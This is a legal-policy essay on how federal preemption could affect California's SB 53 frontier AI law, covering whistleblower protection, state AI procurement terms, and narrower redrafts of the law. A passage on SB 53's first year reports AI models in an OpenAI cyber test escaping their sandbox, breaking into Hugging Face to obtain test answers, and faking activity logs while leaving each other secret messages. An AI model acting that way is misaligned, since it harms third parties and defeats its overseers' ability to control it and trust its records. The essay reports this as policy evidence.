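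Two earlier Ninth Circuit decisions favored state law. In 2009, the court let claims over an airplane's stairs go ahead because federal regulators had set no requirements for them, so field preemption in aviation depends partly on how closely regulators have covered the particular subject. In 2010, the court held that the Airline Deregulation Act, which has a listed-subject clause covering airline prices, routes and services, did not preempt Ventress's own retaliation claims. The same claims failed four years later because they fell within an implied field of federal safety regulation. A listed-subject clause like the one in the July FRONTIER Act would threaten a frontier AI framework very directly, but a whistleblower claim could be at greater risk if Congress said nothing about preemption.

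Losing a state claim can also leave an aviation worker without a trial. Proskauer's *Williams v. United Airlines, Inc* (2007) summarizes a Ninth Circuit ruling that employees cannot sue under the federal aviation whistleblower program. They can only complain to the Secretary of Labor.

### An employee dismissed over a lawful model

Suppose Congress requires federal approval of a frontier model's safeguards, and courts read that law as implicitly barring states from regulating frontier AI safety. An evaluator at a large developer discovers that an approved model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Her employer has followed every rule. She tells California's attorney general, and the company fires her.

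Neither Section 1102.5 nor the possible exception in *Ventress* for violations of federal standards would help her, because she has not reported a violation. She would have to rely on SB 53's protection for people who report catastrophic dangers.

The outcome would then depend largely on the company's explanation. If it said that she had missed deadlines, a jury could decide from her work records whether that was the real reason. Her claim would resemble the one in *English* and would probably survive. But the company might say that she was a poor evaluator who kept failing models that met the federal standard. If federal rules also specified how evaluators must test models, a jury might have to decide whether her tests were sound, much as a jury in *Ventress* might have had to consider medical fitness. A developer could therefore improve its chances of preemption by giving a technical reason.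 Judges could limit this tactic by asking the jury only whether the company really acted for the reason it gave.

SB 53's requirement of reasonable cause raises a similar difficulty. The company would argue that no competent evaluator could think an approved model was so dangerous, and that a jury that sided with the whistleblower would be overruling the federal agency. The better answer is that a jury could find her belief reasonable without deciding that the agency should have rejected the model. A reasonable belief can be wrong, and she might also have seen test results that the agency had not.

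California could protect any report that an employee makes to a government agency in good faith, the standard SB 53 already uses for access to the anonymous channel. A jury would then have to judge only the employee's honesty, not the science behind the report. The drawback is that companies would find it harder to discipline an employee who was sincere but careless.

If federal law were held to occupy the safety field by implication, the internal reporting channel would be at greater risk of preemption than the ban on retaliation, because the channel affects how a company learns of dangers and who inside the company hears about them. California could reply that the company remains free to decide what to do about a report. That might satisfy a judge who looked for an effect on safety levels. It would be less convincing to a judge who read the effect test as broadly as Judge Karas did in the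 Indian Point case, or if the federal agency had its own rules on internal reporting.

### Employee reports under the FRONTIER Act

The July FRONTIER Act bill has no whistleblower section, and Congresswoman Trahan's office did not mention employee protection in its summary of the preemption clause.

The wording of the clause strongly favors the ban on retaliation. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, risk transparency means disclosure "by a developer," and incident reporting means reporting "by a developer." A whistleblower speaks for herself, usually against the company's wishes, although a developer might argue that an employee's report counts as its own because companies act through their employees. The ban also does not require the company to disclose anything.

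A developer could argue from *National Meat* that the retaliation ban works like a disclosure requirement, because California would receive through employees the same information about catastrophic risk that it could no longer demand from the company. This argument seems weak. California's meat sales ban worked because slaughterhouses had to change how they handled animals, whereas an AI company can obey the retaliation ban by not punishing employees, whether or not anyone reports anything.

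The anonymous channel probably falls outside the closed subjects too, because it is neither an outside audit nor a report to government. The case for its monthly updates is weaker. They tell an employee how the company is handling a possible catastrophic risk, which may count as risk transparency because that subject includes disclosure to "any State, member of the public, or other person."

A court should probably not read the phrase so literally. States and members of the public are outsiders, which suggests that "other person" also means an outsider, but covered employees help a company manage these risks from within. The argument for preemption would be stronger if the employee had left the company before the update was due. The quarterly reports seem safer from preemption because they go to the people who run the company.

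If a court struck down the updates, California could keep the rest of the channel. But employees would have less reason to trust it, since they might never learn whether anyone had acted on a report.

### The federal whistleblower proposals

The U.S. House of Representatives' June draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, had a whistleblower section that applied to employers generally, not just AI developers. Current and former employees and contractors could report violations of federal law related to AI to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their own managers.

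A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor under the procedure federal law uses for aviation whistleblowers. But unlike the employee in *Williams*, she could take her case to a federal jury if the Secretary had not decided it within 180 days. If she won, she could get her job back, double back pay, damages and legal fees. An employment contract could not waive these rights or force her into arbitration.

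Bullock called the draft's lack of effective whistleblower protection a serious defect. In Bullock's reading, the whistleblower section protected only people who reported violations of federal law, and it added little because state laws such as California's already protect them. Bullock considered it crucial to also protect people who report lawful dangers, since a company could create a serious national security risk without breaking any law.

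Bullock is right about the main gap, but the section was not entirely redundant. It would have protected contractors, whom California's law does not cover, and its rules on back pay and arbitration could have helped employees. The draft also protected "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the federal civil service law, one of which covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. A dismissed evaluator could have argued that this language protected her, but a court might have ruled that those paragraphs apply only to government employees. The draft needed a clearer sentence if its sponsors wanted to protect people like her.

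Bullock's preferred model is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced on May 15, 2025. Obernolte, who later cosponsored the narrower June draft, introduced the House version, according to the National Whistleblower Center. Under the bill, reportable violations include failing to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI. The bill also protects reports of security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology. AIWI, a group that works on AI whistleblowing, notes that the bill covers former employees and contractors and protects reports to managers, but would like it to cover more people.

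| | Covers contractors | Protects reports of dangers that break no law |
|---|---|---|
| California's section 1102.5 | No | No |
| SB 53 | No | Yes, but only for catastrophic risks |
| New York's general law | Yes | Yes |
| June draft | Yes | Probably not |
| Grassley's bill | Yes | Yes |

Support for Grassley's bill has grown. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley welcomed a letter from 22 groups and criticized AI companies' alleged use of severance and nondisclosure agreements to keep people quiet. But Congress has not passed the bill, which will expire with the current Congress in January 2027.

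If federal law impliedly occupied the field of AI safety, a federal right like the one in Grassley's bill would solve the evaluator's problem. A jury could consider whether she had good reason to fear the model, because Congress would have authorized the lawsuit. The federal right would not necessarily displace SB 53's protections. Under *English*, a state claim can survive alongside a federal one, even if the state offers different remedies.

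The June draft would probably have left the retaliation ban in place as well, because it would have displaced only laws on model development, and firing an evaluator is not part of developing a model. Trahan's office nevertheless regarded whistleblower standards as a federal matter. The anonymous reporting channel would have been easier to challenge, since many of the reports would concern a model the company was still testing.

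## Procurement: Wisconsin's contract ban, Los Angeles fleet rules and AI purchasing

If federal preemption stopped a state from requiring safety frameworks or incident reports from every frontier developer, the state could still ask for them when it buys AI for its own offices. Preemption generally stops states from regulating, and a customer who sets terms for its purchases is not regulating in the usual sense. Lawyers call this the market participant doctrine. It began in cases about interstate trade. In 1980, the Supreme Court let South Dakota sell its cement only to in-state customers during a shortage, partly because private sellers may choose their customers. Courts later used the same idea to protect state purchases from preemption by federal statutes.

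The doctrine needs a limit, because refusing to buy from a company can punish it much as a fine would. The Supreme Court worked out that limit in two labor cases.

### Wisconsin's contract ban

In 1980 Wisconsin stopped buying products from companies that repeatedly broke the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA), the federal law on unions and employers. The state barred a company for three years if, in three separate cases within five years, courts had enforced orders against it from the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that administers the Act.

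In 1982, Wisconsin listed Gould Inc., a company based in Illinois. The Board had issued four orders against Gould's divisions, but none of those divisions was in Wisconsin and Gould no longer owned any of them. The state refused to sign new contracts with Gould until 1985. It also refused to buy other companies' products that contained Gould components.

In *Wisconsin Department of Industry, Labor and Human Relations v. Gould Inc.* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the state. Justice Blackmun reasoned that Wisconsin could not have forbidden private companies to deal with Gould, because that would have added a state penalty to the remedies Congress had chosen. He thought it made little difference that Wisconsin had used its own money instead. The state admitted that it wanted to deter labor violations, and Blackmun called the ban "tantamount to regulation." At least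 four other states had similar laws, and he worried that each one would further weaken the National Labor Relations Board's control.

Private buyers may boycott companies that break labor law, but Blackmun replied that a government must accept special limits because of its unique power. He left open that a state could justify some purchasing rules that affect labor, either because they addressed a real procurement problem or local economic need, or because Congress had deliberately left the spending decision to the states. Wisconsin could not use either argument because its ban applied automatically, whatever the state was buying.

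### The Boston Harbor cleanup

Seven years later, Blackmun wrote for another unanimous Court in a case usually called *Boston Harbor* (1993), and this time the government won. A court had ordered the Massachusetts Water Resources Authority to clean up the harbor, a project expected to cost $6.1 billion over ten years, and had made no allowance for delays caused by labor disputes.

The Authority's project manager therefore negotiated an agreement with the building unions, which promised not to strike for ten years. In return, contractors had to hire mainly through union halls, and their workers had to join a union within seven days. The Authority made every winning bidder accept these terms. An association of nonunion contractors sued, arguing that the NLRA preempted the requirement.

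Blackmun upheld it because the Authority was acting as an owner that wanted its construction project finished quickly and cheaply. A private owner could have demanded the same terms, and Congress had expressly allowed such agreements in the construction industry. He also noted that the Authority had tailored the condition to one job (FindLaw's text of the opinion). But a condition can cover more than one job. The Second Circuit later upheld New York City's labor agreements for multiple construction projects, which it could not distinguish from the Boston agreement.

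The two cases suggest asking whether a condition concerns what the state is buying. The Boston agreement governed work the Authority was paying for, and a contractor could run its other building sites as it liked. Wisconsin's ban was unrelated to the quality or delivery of Gould's products, and it punished the company for what its former divisions had done in other states. A state's case is also stronger if private buyers ask their suppliers for the same thing.

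*Boston Harbor* is less clear about policy aims. Blackmun described a state that acts as a market participant "with no interest in setting policy," but governments often buy things with some policy in mind, as Los Angeles's air pollution regulator openly did.

### Clean vehicles for public and private fleets

In 2000 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, the air pollution agency for the Los Angeles area, adopted six rules covering different operators of fleets of 15 or more vehicles. When operators added or replaced vehicles, they had to choose cleaner ones, in most cases ones that did not run on diesel.

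| Vehicles | Government fleets | Private fleets working for government | Other private fleets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street sweepers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cars and lighter trucks | Yes | No | No |
| Transit buses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Garbage trucks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Airport shuttles and taxis | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other heavy vehicles | Yes | No | No |

Engine makers sued under the federal Clean Air Act, which bars states from adopting or enforcing "any standard relating to the control of emissions" from new vehicles. California can ask for a federal waiver to set its own standards, but the district had no waiver for these rules. It argued that it had not set a standard, because it only told buyers to choose among vehicles that California had already certified for sale.

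The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument 8–1 in *Engine Manufacturers Association v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* (2004). Justice Scalia reasoned that a manufacturer's right to sell a vehicle is meaningless if customers have no right to buy it. He added that if one district could restrict purchases, every other district could too, and together they would undo the federal scheme. A state would face the same objection if it required private hospitals and banks to buy AI only from developers with a published framework.

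Scalia thought federal law probably preempted at least part of the rules but sent the case back to the lower courts. Waste360's *Fleet Rules Aflutter* explained that those courts still had to consider whether some of the rules were internal state purchasing decisions.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the rules for state and local government fleets in *Engine Manufacturers Association v. South Coast Air Quality Maintenance District* (2007). Under the test Judge William Fletcher applied, a government acts as a buyer if its rule either reflects its own interest in efficient purchasing, judged by how private buyers typically behave, or is so narrow that it probably addresses a specific purchasing problem and not a general policy. The public fleet rules met the first condition, so Fletcher did not need to apply the second.

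The engine makers objected that the district wanted to clean the air, not buy efficiently. Fletcher answered that "efficient" does not just mean cheap. Private buyers also consider things other than price, and FedEx and UPS had both decided to add cleaner vehicles to their fleets. A government may therefore pursue a policy through its purchases, as long as it is actually buying something. The public and private fleet rules had the same purpose and covered similar trucks, but the public rules did better because the government was choosing its own garbage trucks rather than telling a private company which trucks to buy.

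Fletcher took his test from *Lockyer*, an earlier Ninth Circuit case about a California law that restricted how private employers that received more than $10,000 in state funds could spend that money on union campaigns. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed *Lockyer* in 2008, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Brown*. But both courts treated the law as regulation, so the reversal did not undermine the test for telling a buyer from a regulator.

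Another part of the 2007 decision is weaker now. Fletcher thought the rules for public fleets could count as purchasing decisions even if the district enforced them with fines and criminal penalties. But in *American Trucking Associations v. City of Los Angeles* (2013), a case under a different federal statute, the Supreme Court held that the city's port was regulating when it used criminal penalties to enforce its contract terms for trucking companies. A private customer can't have its supplier prosecuted for breaking a contract, so a state with AI contract terms would be wise to enforce them as other customers do, by ending the contract or suing for damages.

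The Ninth Circuit left the private fleet rules to the trial court, but the parties settled. According to Automotive Fleet's *Federal Court Upholds Clean Fleet Rules in Southern California*, the district could keep applying its rules to public fleets and to private fleets under contract to a public body. It gave up the rest, including the rules for federal fleets.

The district later rewrote its garbage truck rule to match. South Coast AQMD's *Rule 1193. Clean On-Road Residential and Commercial Refuse Collection Vehicles* (2000), as amended in 2010, covers vehicles used "by or for governmental agencies." It still slightly restricts haulers' private work. A hauler that retires a diesel truck from a city contract to comply with the rule can use that truck for private customers only if it replaces an older truck. Because the case settled, no appeals court ruled on how far such a condition can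 restrict a contractor's other business.

### California's order on AI vendors

California began to use its position as an AI customer on March 30, 2026, when Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026). The order gave two state departments 120 days to recommend new certifications for AI vendors, which the state "may" then include in its contracts. Vendors would have to attest to and explain their policies, according to Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026). The certifications would cover safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations, as summarized by Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site.

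These demands overlap very little with SB 53. A developer could explain how it keeps a model from producing illegal images or discriminating against benefit applicants without saying anything about stolen model weights or loss of control. The order also lacks the force of law and, as Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) points out, does not tell agencies to reconsider existing contracts.

The departments' deadline was July 28. They do not seem to have published their recommendations by early December, so it is unclear what a model developer would have to sign.

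In June, California set up contracts that let state and local bodies buy generative AI tools for ordinary office work on pre-negotiated terms. The California Department of Technology's *New Statewide IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contracts* (2026) described these uses as "low-risk." That label could make it harder for California to add a catastrophic risk framework to the terms later, because developers could object that information about bioweapons risk is irrelevant to buying a tool for drafting memos.

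No federal statute threatens the order today. If one did, a developer would look for signs that California was acting as a regulator. The order's preamble mostly suggests a careful customer, since it talks about using AI to benefit Californians while protecting privacy and civil liberties. The Governor of California's press release, *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026), helps the state less because it presents the order as a response to weaker federal protections. *California Publishes Executive Order on AI*, by the law firm Baker Botts, described procurement under the order as a way to "shape market behavior." Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, a wider aim of this kind would not defeat the certifications if they applied only to what the state bought. A court that took *Boston Harbor*'s remark about policy literally might be less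 favorable to the state.

The order also directs the state's chief information security officer to review federal supply chain warnings independently. The Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to support certain surveillance and weapons uses, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up*. California could therefore keep buying from a developer that a federal agency had excluded.

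### Three contract terms

If Congress created federal licenses for frontier models without mentioning state purchasing, and courts held that only federal law could regulate frontier AI safety, California could still try to put some of SB 53's duties into its contracts.

California might start by requiring a safety framework for the model it was buying. The framework would explain how the developer had tested the model, what safeguards it used and how it protected the version that handled state data. California would have a good chance of keeping this requirement despite federal preemption, because it concerns the product, as the clean-vehicle criteria did, and because large private customers also want to know how a supplier manages risk.

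The parts about catastrophic risk would be harder to justify, because an agency that uses a model to draft memos is no more exposed to a bioweapon than anyone else. California could answer that it needs a reliable supplier. If a federal regulator could suspend a dangerous model, every agency using it might lose service overnight, so the state would have reason to ask how close the model was to being suspended. This argument is stronger for a system that helps run hospitals than for a writing assistant, and it supports asking for a summary of the risk more than for all ten topics in an SB 53 framework.

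A contract term requiring notice of incidents would be the easiest to defend, because a customer needs to know if someone has tampered with the model it uses or if an important safeguard has failed. California could also set a shorter deadline than SB 53 does. But the term would miss deception in the laboratory, like the customer notice imagined for Illinois, because the developer would have to report only incidents that affected the state's product.

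California might therefore require disclosure about all of a developer's models, including those the state does not buy. This would preserve the most of SB 53, but it looks much more like Wisconsin's ban. The state would be using a contract for office software to get information about conduct outside that contract, and it would reject a good product if the developer refused to provide that information.

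California could point out that, unlike Wisconsin, it was not punishing anyone for past violations, and that a company's general record helps a buyer judge its reliability. If thieves stole one model's weights, for example, the developer might store the state's model just as carelessly. That is a fair reason to ask about security systems the two models share, but it does not explain why a purchasing office needs the results of biological tests on a model the developer uses only internally. A court would probably treat a demand that broad as regulation.

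States often buy AI inside another company's product, and the company selling it may not have the information these terms require. It would have to get the framework from the model's developer. *Gould* does not rule out requiring this. Wisconsin also refused to buy products with Gould components, but that was not why the Court struck down its ban. The model inside a state's benefits software affects how the software works, so a condition about that model concerns what the state is buying.

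### The FRONTIER Act's procurement exception

The July bill would improve the states' position, because it exempts rules on state governments' purchase and use of AI from its ban on state duties. The exception matters most for incident notices. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, incident reporting is closed to state law and covers reports to any "State, agency, regulator, or other governmental entity," which includes a state that buys AI. Without the exception, a developer could argue that a public hospital is barred from requiring notice when the hospital's own AI system fails.

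The exception would probably protect the framework term too. Unlike the bill's consumer protection exception, it has no condition about developers' duties, so a state could ask how a developer had evaluated the model being sold.

It is unclear whether a company-wide term counts as a procurement rule. A rule about which companies the state may buy from literally governs procurement, even if it covers models the state will never use. But a court applying a functional test, as in *National Meat*, might find that the rule governs the developer's other work and uses procurement only as leverage. The literal reading fits the text better, but the functional reading does more to stop a state from reimposing SB 53's requirements through a small software contract.

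An express exception could protect more than *Boston Harbor* does. As Judge Fletcher explained, the market participant doctrine is a presumption about what Congress intended, so its scope can vary by statute. *Gould* allowed for spending decisions that Congress had deliberately left to the states. A court could therefore uphold a purchasing rule under the bill without finding that the state had acted like a private customer.

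But the exception provides only that "nothing in this section" affects state purchasing rules, so it limits the bill's preemption clause and may not prevent an ordinary conflict with the rest of the bill. Suppose California refused to buy from any developer that had broken its federal framework duty. The developer would argue that California had added its own penalty to the federal ones, as Wisconsin had. The state could reply that the bill lets state attorneys general sue over some violations, whereas the NLRA left enforcement to a single federal board. That difference is real, but Congress would also have chosen the penalties in those lawsuits, and they don't include losing state contracts, so the *Gould* limit could still apply to a ban on violators. Congress could remove the doubt by writing "nothing in this Act" instead.

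The exception may also leave out cities. It covers purchases "by State governments," while other parts of the same section mention states and their political subdivisions separately, so a developer could argue that Congress omitted cities on purpose. A city could then rely on the market participant doctrine, which the Ninth Circuit has applied to local governments and to express preemption clauses. The state could more safely put the terms in statewide contracts and let cities buy through those, although a court might still ask whether the state or the city was really the buyer.

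### Whether state contracts would move a large developer

A contract term works only if the developer wants the contract. The Bloomberg Government opinion piece argued that AI vendors cannot afford to walk away from California. That may be true of a small company that sells mainly to governments, but it is less obvious for a frontier developer with customers around the world.

California does not seem to publish a total for its AI spending, and other figures are limited. NationGraph's *California's AI Procurement Clock Ran Out and the RFPs Started Pouring In* (2026) counted nine AI-related requests for bids in the state in the 30 days ending August 27, compared with an average of 2.8 a month over the previous year. NationGraph linked the increase to the July deadline in Newsom's order. But nine is a small number, and the requests came from buyers such as sewer systems and housing authorities,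 which would often want a finished product rather than direct access to a frontier model. The count also doesn't measure how much money was involved.

If California bought AI subscriptions for 200,000 employees at $30 a month each, it would spend $72 million a year. That would be about 14% of revenue for a company that just met SB 53's $500 million threshold for a large developer, but less than 1% for a company with $10 billion in revenue. The state might well divide the work among several suppliers, which would leave each with less. The largest developers could therefore give up the money if they strongly objected to a contract term.

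Developers would often have no reason to refuse a state's contract terms, because some are easy to meet. A developer that already publishes a framework could attach it to a bid with almost no extra work, and one that already warns business customers about security problems could add the state to its list. Even a modest contract might be enough to get developers to accept those terms. They are most likely to refuse a demand for information about unreleased models, which could expose research plans or trade secrets. That demand is also the term that would replace the largest part of SB 53.

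States could increase the pressure by adopting the same terms together. That might also increase their legal risk, because Blackmun counted other states' bans as a reason to strike down Wisconsin's. In the fleet case, however, Fletcher noted that the engine makers had cited no case in which a state's market power defeated the doctrine and had offered no evidence of the public fleets' share of the vehicle market. States that jointly adopted ordinary product terms would probably be safe under Fletcher's reasoning, but a joint refusal to deal with any developer that kept its internal models secret would be much closer to the ban struck down in *Gould*.

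Any developer could also avoid the terms by not selling to the states. SB 53 applies to a frontier developer whether or not California is a customer, but the state would learn nothing from a purchasing rule about a company that trained a dangerous model and kept it for its own use.

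## What SB 53 would still do under each aim

SB 53 covers companies because of the models they train. A consumer, employment or procurement law would cover them because they have customers, staff or a state contract, so it would apply to some companies that SB 53 doesn't cover and leave out some that it does. How much California would lose by switching also depends on how much SB 53 achieves now.

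### SB 53 in its first year

No official incident figures exist yet, because the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first yearly summary until 2027. The best evidence so far comes from an OpenAI test that went wrong in the summer of 2026.

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the models to a test environment without internet access. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged its role five days later, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The California Assembly Privacy and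 Consumer Protection Committee said the intrusion had lasted several days and spread to accounts on other online services.

At an Assembly hearing on August 10, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception category could have applied. Arnold and Llerena thought that category's requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest to meet.

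The state's answer was debatable. Later in August, the research nonprofit METR reported that the AI agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which makes it easier to argue that the agents deceived OpenAI. But a reporting duty works badly if a company needs a long investigation to find out whether it must report. Even if a report had been required, it would have had to give only the date, the reason the incident qualified, a brief description and whether the company was using the model internally.

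The published frameworks have been more useful, because outsiders can compare a company's promises with its conduct. In September a watchdog group, the Midas Project, said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control. The group thought this might have broken SB 53 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The allegation may be wrong, but without SB 53, no frontier AI law would prohibit a company from dropping such a commitment.

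Frameworks can also affect what companies do. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model had reached a critical safety threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and that the company had paused some internal work on it until it had stronger security. SB 53 may not have caused the pause, though, since the California Legislature found in 2025 that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. The duty to publish probably matters more for companies that would otherwise publish nothing, or stop when publishing became inconvenient.

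Opinions differ on how useful this is. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concluded that SB 53 produces statements of intent, not verified compliance. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer and colleagues, describes the act as a way to gather evidence for later policy, but adds that California still needs to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. The Hugging Face attack makes that criticism of the incident duty hard to dispute.

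California has instead used its ordinary legal powers against OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*) and sued it in November, arguing that its lack of safeguards led to the attack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). A subpoena can demand far more detail than an SB 53 incident report, but an attorney general has to know about an incident before he can investigate it. In this case, the companies had disclosed it themselves.

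### Three redrafts

Each redraft below contains only duties that someone could defend without mentioning catastrophic risk.

**The consumer version** covers any company that offers an AI service to the public in California, however small its model. The company must publish a short account of how it tests and secures the service, and describe each new release's uses, limits and known faults. If a breach or serious fault puts customers at risk, the company must notify them. If more than 500 Californians are affected, it must also notify the attorney general, who enforces consumer law.

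**The employment version** extends California's general whistleblower law to any employee or contractor who reports a substantial danger to the public, even if the employer has broken no law. It also requires large employers to run an anonymous reporting channel. It leaves out SB 53's quarterly reports to directors, which mainly serve to manage risk.

**The procurement version** of SB 53 would be a set of contract terms for companies that supply AI to the state. A supplier would have to explain how it tested and secured the model the state is buying, document each new version, and give notice of any breach or fault involving that model. It would also have to promise not to punish staff who warn the state about the service.

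The table leaves out a version where its aim does not support the duty.

| Duty | Version | Who is covered | Trigger | Who receives the information | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Having a frontier model | The public | Attorney general |
| | Consumer | Companies offering AI to Californians | Offering the service | The public | Attorney general; customers who lose money |
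| | Procurement | State AI suppliers | Bidding for a contract | Purchasing agency | Purchasing agency |
| Model report | SB 53 | Frontier developers; large ones must add risk summaries | Releasing a new model | The public | Attorney general, against large developers |
| | Consumer | Companies offering AI to Californians | Releasing a new version | The public | Attorney general; customers who lose money |
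| | Procurement | State AI suppliers | Delivering a new version | Purchasing agency | Purchasing agency |
| Incident report | SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general, against large developers |
| | Consumer | Companies offering AI to Californians | Breach or fault that puts customers at risk | Customers; attorney general in larger cases | Attorney general; customers who lose money |
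| | Procurement | State AI suppliers | Breach or fault involving the state's model | Purchasing agency | Purchasing agency |
| Internal-use risk summary | SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Assessing the risk; normally sent every three months | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general |
| Whistleblower protection | SB 53 | Frontier developers, for their safety staff | Report of a catastrophic danger or a violation | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers | Employee; Labor Commissioner |
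| | Employment | All employers, for employees and contractors | Report of a substantial danger or a violation | Public authorities, managers | Employee; Labor Commissioner |
| | Procurement | State AI suppliers, for staff on the contract | Warning about the state's service | Purchasing agency | Purchasing agency |

None of the redrafts includes the internal-use risk summary. Customers cannot buy a model that a company keeps for itself, and the state has no contract for it. The company's staff work with the model, and a labor law could reasonably require the company to tell them if it uses the model to monitor or evaluate them. But that information would not help an emergency official judge whether the model could escape the company's control.

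### An internal model and a theft

Larkfield is a hypothetical California investment firm with revenue of $3 billion a year. It trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations and uses it only for its own research. It offers no AI services and sells nothing to the state. Thieves copy the model's weights but take no customer data, and nobody has been hurt.

None of the three redrafts would require Larkfield to report the theft to a public authority. Larkfield has no AI customers to notify under the consumer version, so it would not have to notify the attorney general either. The procurement version would not apply, because Larkfield has no contract with the state. The employment version would bar Larkfield from punishing a worker who reports the theft, but would not require the company itself to report anything. California's data breach law would not require a report either,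 because the thieves took no personal information.

SB 53 would not require a report of the theft either, because a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury." The 24-hour warning about an imminent danger also would not apply, since it covers only critical safety incidents. If the thieves later used the model in an attack that injured someone, Larkfield would have to report the theft once it discovered the connection, but by then the state might already know about the attack.

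SB 53 still does more here than the redrafts. Larkfield's revenue makes it a large frontier developer, so it must publish a framework explaining how it secures unreleased weights. If it had promised to keep them on isolated servers but had not, the attorney general could seek a penalty. Larkfield must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of the model. Those summaries might not mention the theft, because a stolen copy is not part of Larkfield's own use. But the state would have a good chance of knowing that Larkfield had a powerful model, and officials who later heard rumors of a theft would know whom to ask.

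If Larkfield were a start-up with revenue of $20 million, it would still be a frontier developer because of the computing power it used, but only large developers have to produce the framework and the summaries. It also would not have to publish a transparency report as long as it kept the model to itself. California could then learn nothing about the model or the theft from any required document.

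Arnold and Llerena recommend that states require reports of model theft even when nobody is harmed. If California made that change before Congress displaced SB 53, the state would lose much more by switching to a different aim, because it would have just started requiring reports of thefts like Larkfield's.

### Changing one fact at a time

The table shows whether each law would bring the theft to a public authority if one fact about the original Larkfield changed.

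| Changed fact | SB 53 | Consumer | Employment | Procurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No | No |
| Larkfield sells a chatbot built on the model | No | Probably | No | No |
| The state buys a service built on the model | No | No | No | Yes |
| An employee wants to report the theft | Protected if she qualifies | Not protected | Protected if the danger is substantial | Not protected |

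With a chatbot on the market, Larkfield would probably have to give notice of the theft under the consumer version, even though no customer data were taken. Thieves with their own copy of a model can search it for weaknesses for as long as they like, then use those weaknesses against the chatbot's customers. A bank that uses the chatbot to answer its own clients would have good reason to want that notice. Larkfield might object that the service still works normally, so it would help for legislators to list the theft of weights as a breach that puts customers at risk.

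The attorney general would then learn of a theft that SB 53 does not require Larkfield to report, but so would thousands of customers, and soon the press. Publicity could help other companies check their own security. It could also alert the thieves that Larkfield had noticed them, or attract more attackers before the company had fixed the problem. Briefly delaying the notice at the request of the police would reduce this risk, but a consumer notice cannot stay confidential the way an SB 53 report can.

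If the state bought a service built on the stolen model, its contract would require Larkfield to tell the purchasing agency about the theft. But if Larkfield supplied a small writing assistant and the thieves took a separate research model, the contract would require no notice. Any notice would go to an office that manages software, whose staff might not see why the theft mattered, so the contract would need to let that office pass the information to emergency officials.

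Suppose a security engineer who guards the model weights wants to tell the attorney general that Larkfield stores the model carelessly. SB 53 would probably count her as a covered employee. If Larkfield ignored the security promises in its framework, she could report that as a violation. Otherwise she would have to argue that the careless storage could contribute to a disaster.

The employment version would protect her more easily, because any substantial danger would be enough. It would also protect an outside contractor who noticed the theft. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility for its protection. The employment version would partly reverse that change.

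But a state cannot rely on employees to report thefts. The engineer may fear for her career despite the law, or assume that a colleague has already called. The few people who know about the theft may also be the ones whose mistakes allowed it. Whistleblower protection works best when the company also has a specific duty, because an employee can then report that her employer has failed to perform it.

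### Coverage lost and coverage gained

A state could pass all three redrafts at once, since they do not conflict, but they would still miss the original Larkfield as long as its employees kept quiet. Arnold and Llerena argue that states most need information about internal use, because developers tend to use their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards. The unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack is an example. A law that applies only when a company has a customer might not apply until months after the most dangerous period.

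The state would also lose a central place to collect reports. Under SB 53, the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may pass incident and employee reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. If three developers reported similar deceptive behavior, one office could notice the pattern. Under the redrafts, one warning might go to customers, another to a purchasing agency and another to a manager.

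The state would mainly gain protection against ordinary harms. SB 53 does not apply to a small company whose medical chatbot recommends the wrong dose, and only the attorney general can sue for its main penalties. The consumer version would require the company to warn its customers and let those who lost money sue. That version would probably help more people in a normal year than SB 53, which addresses disasters that may never happen.

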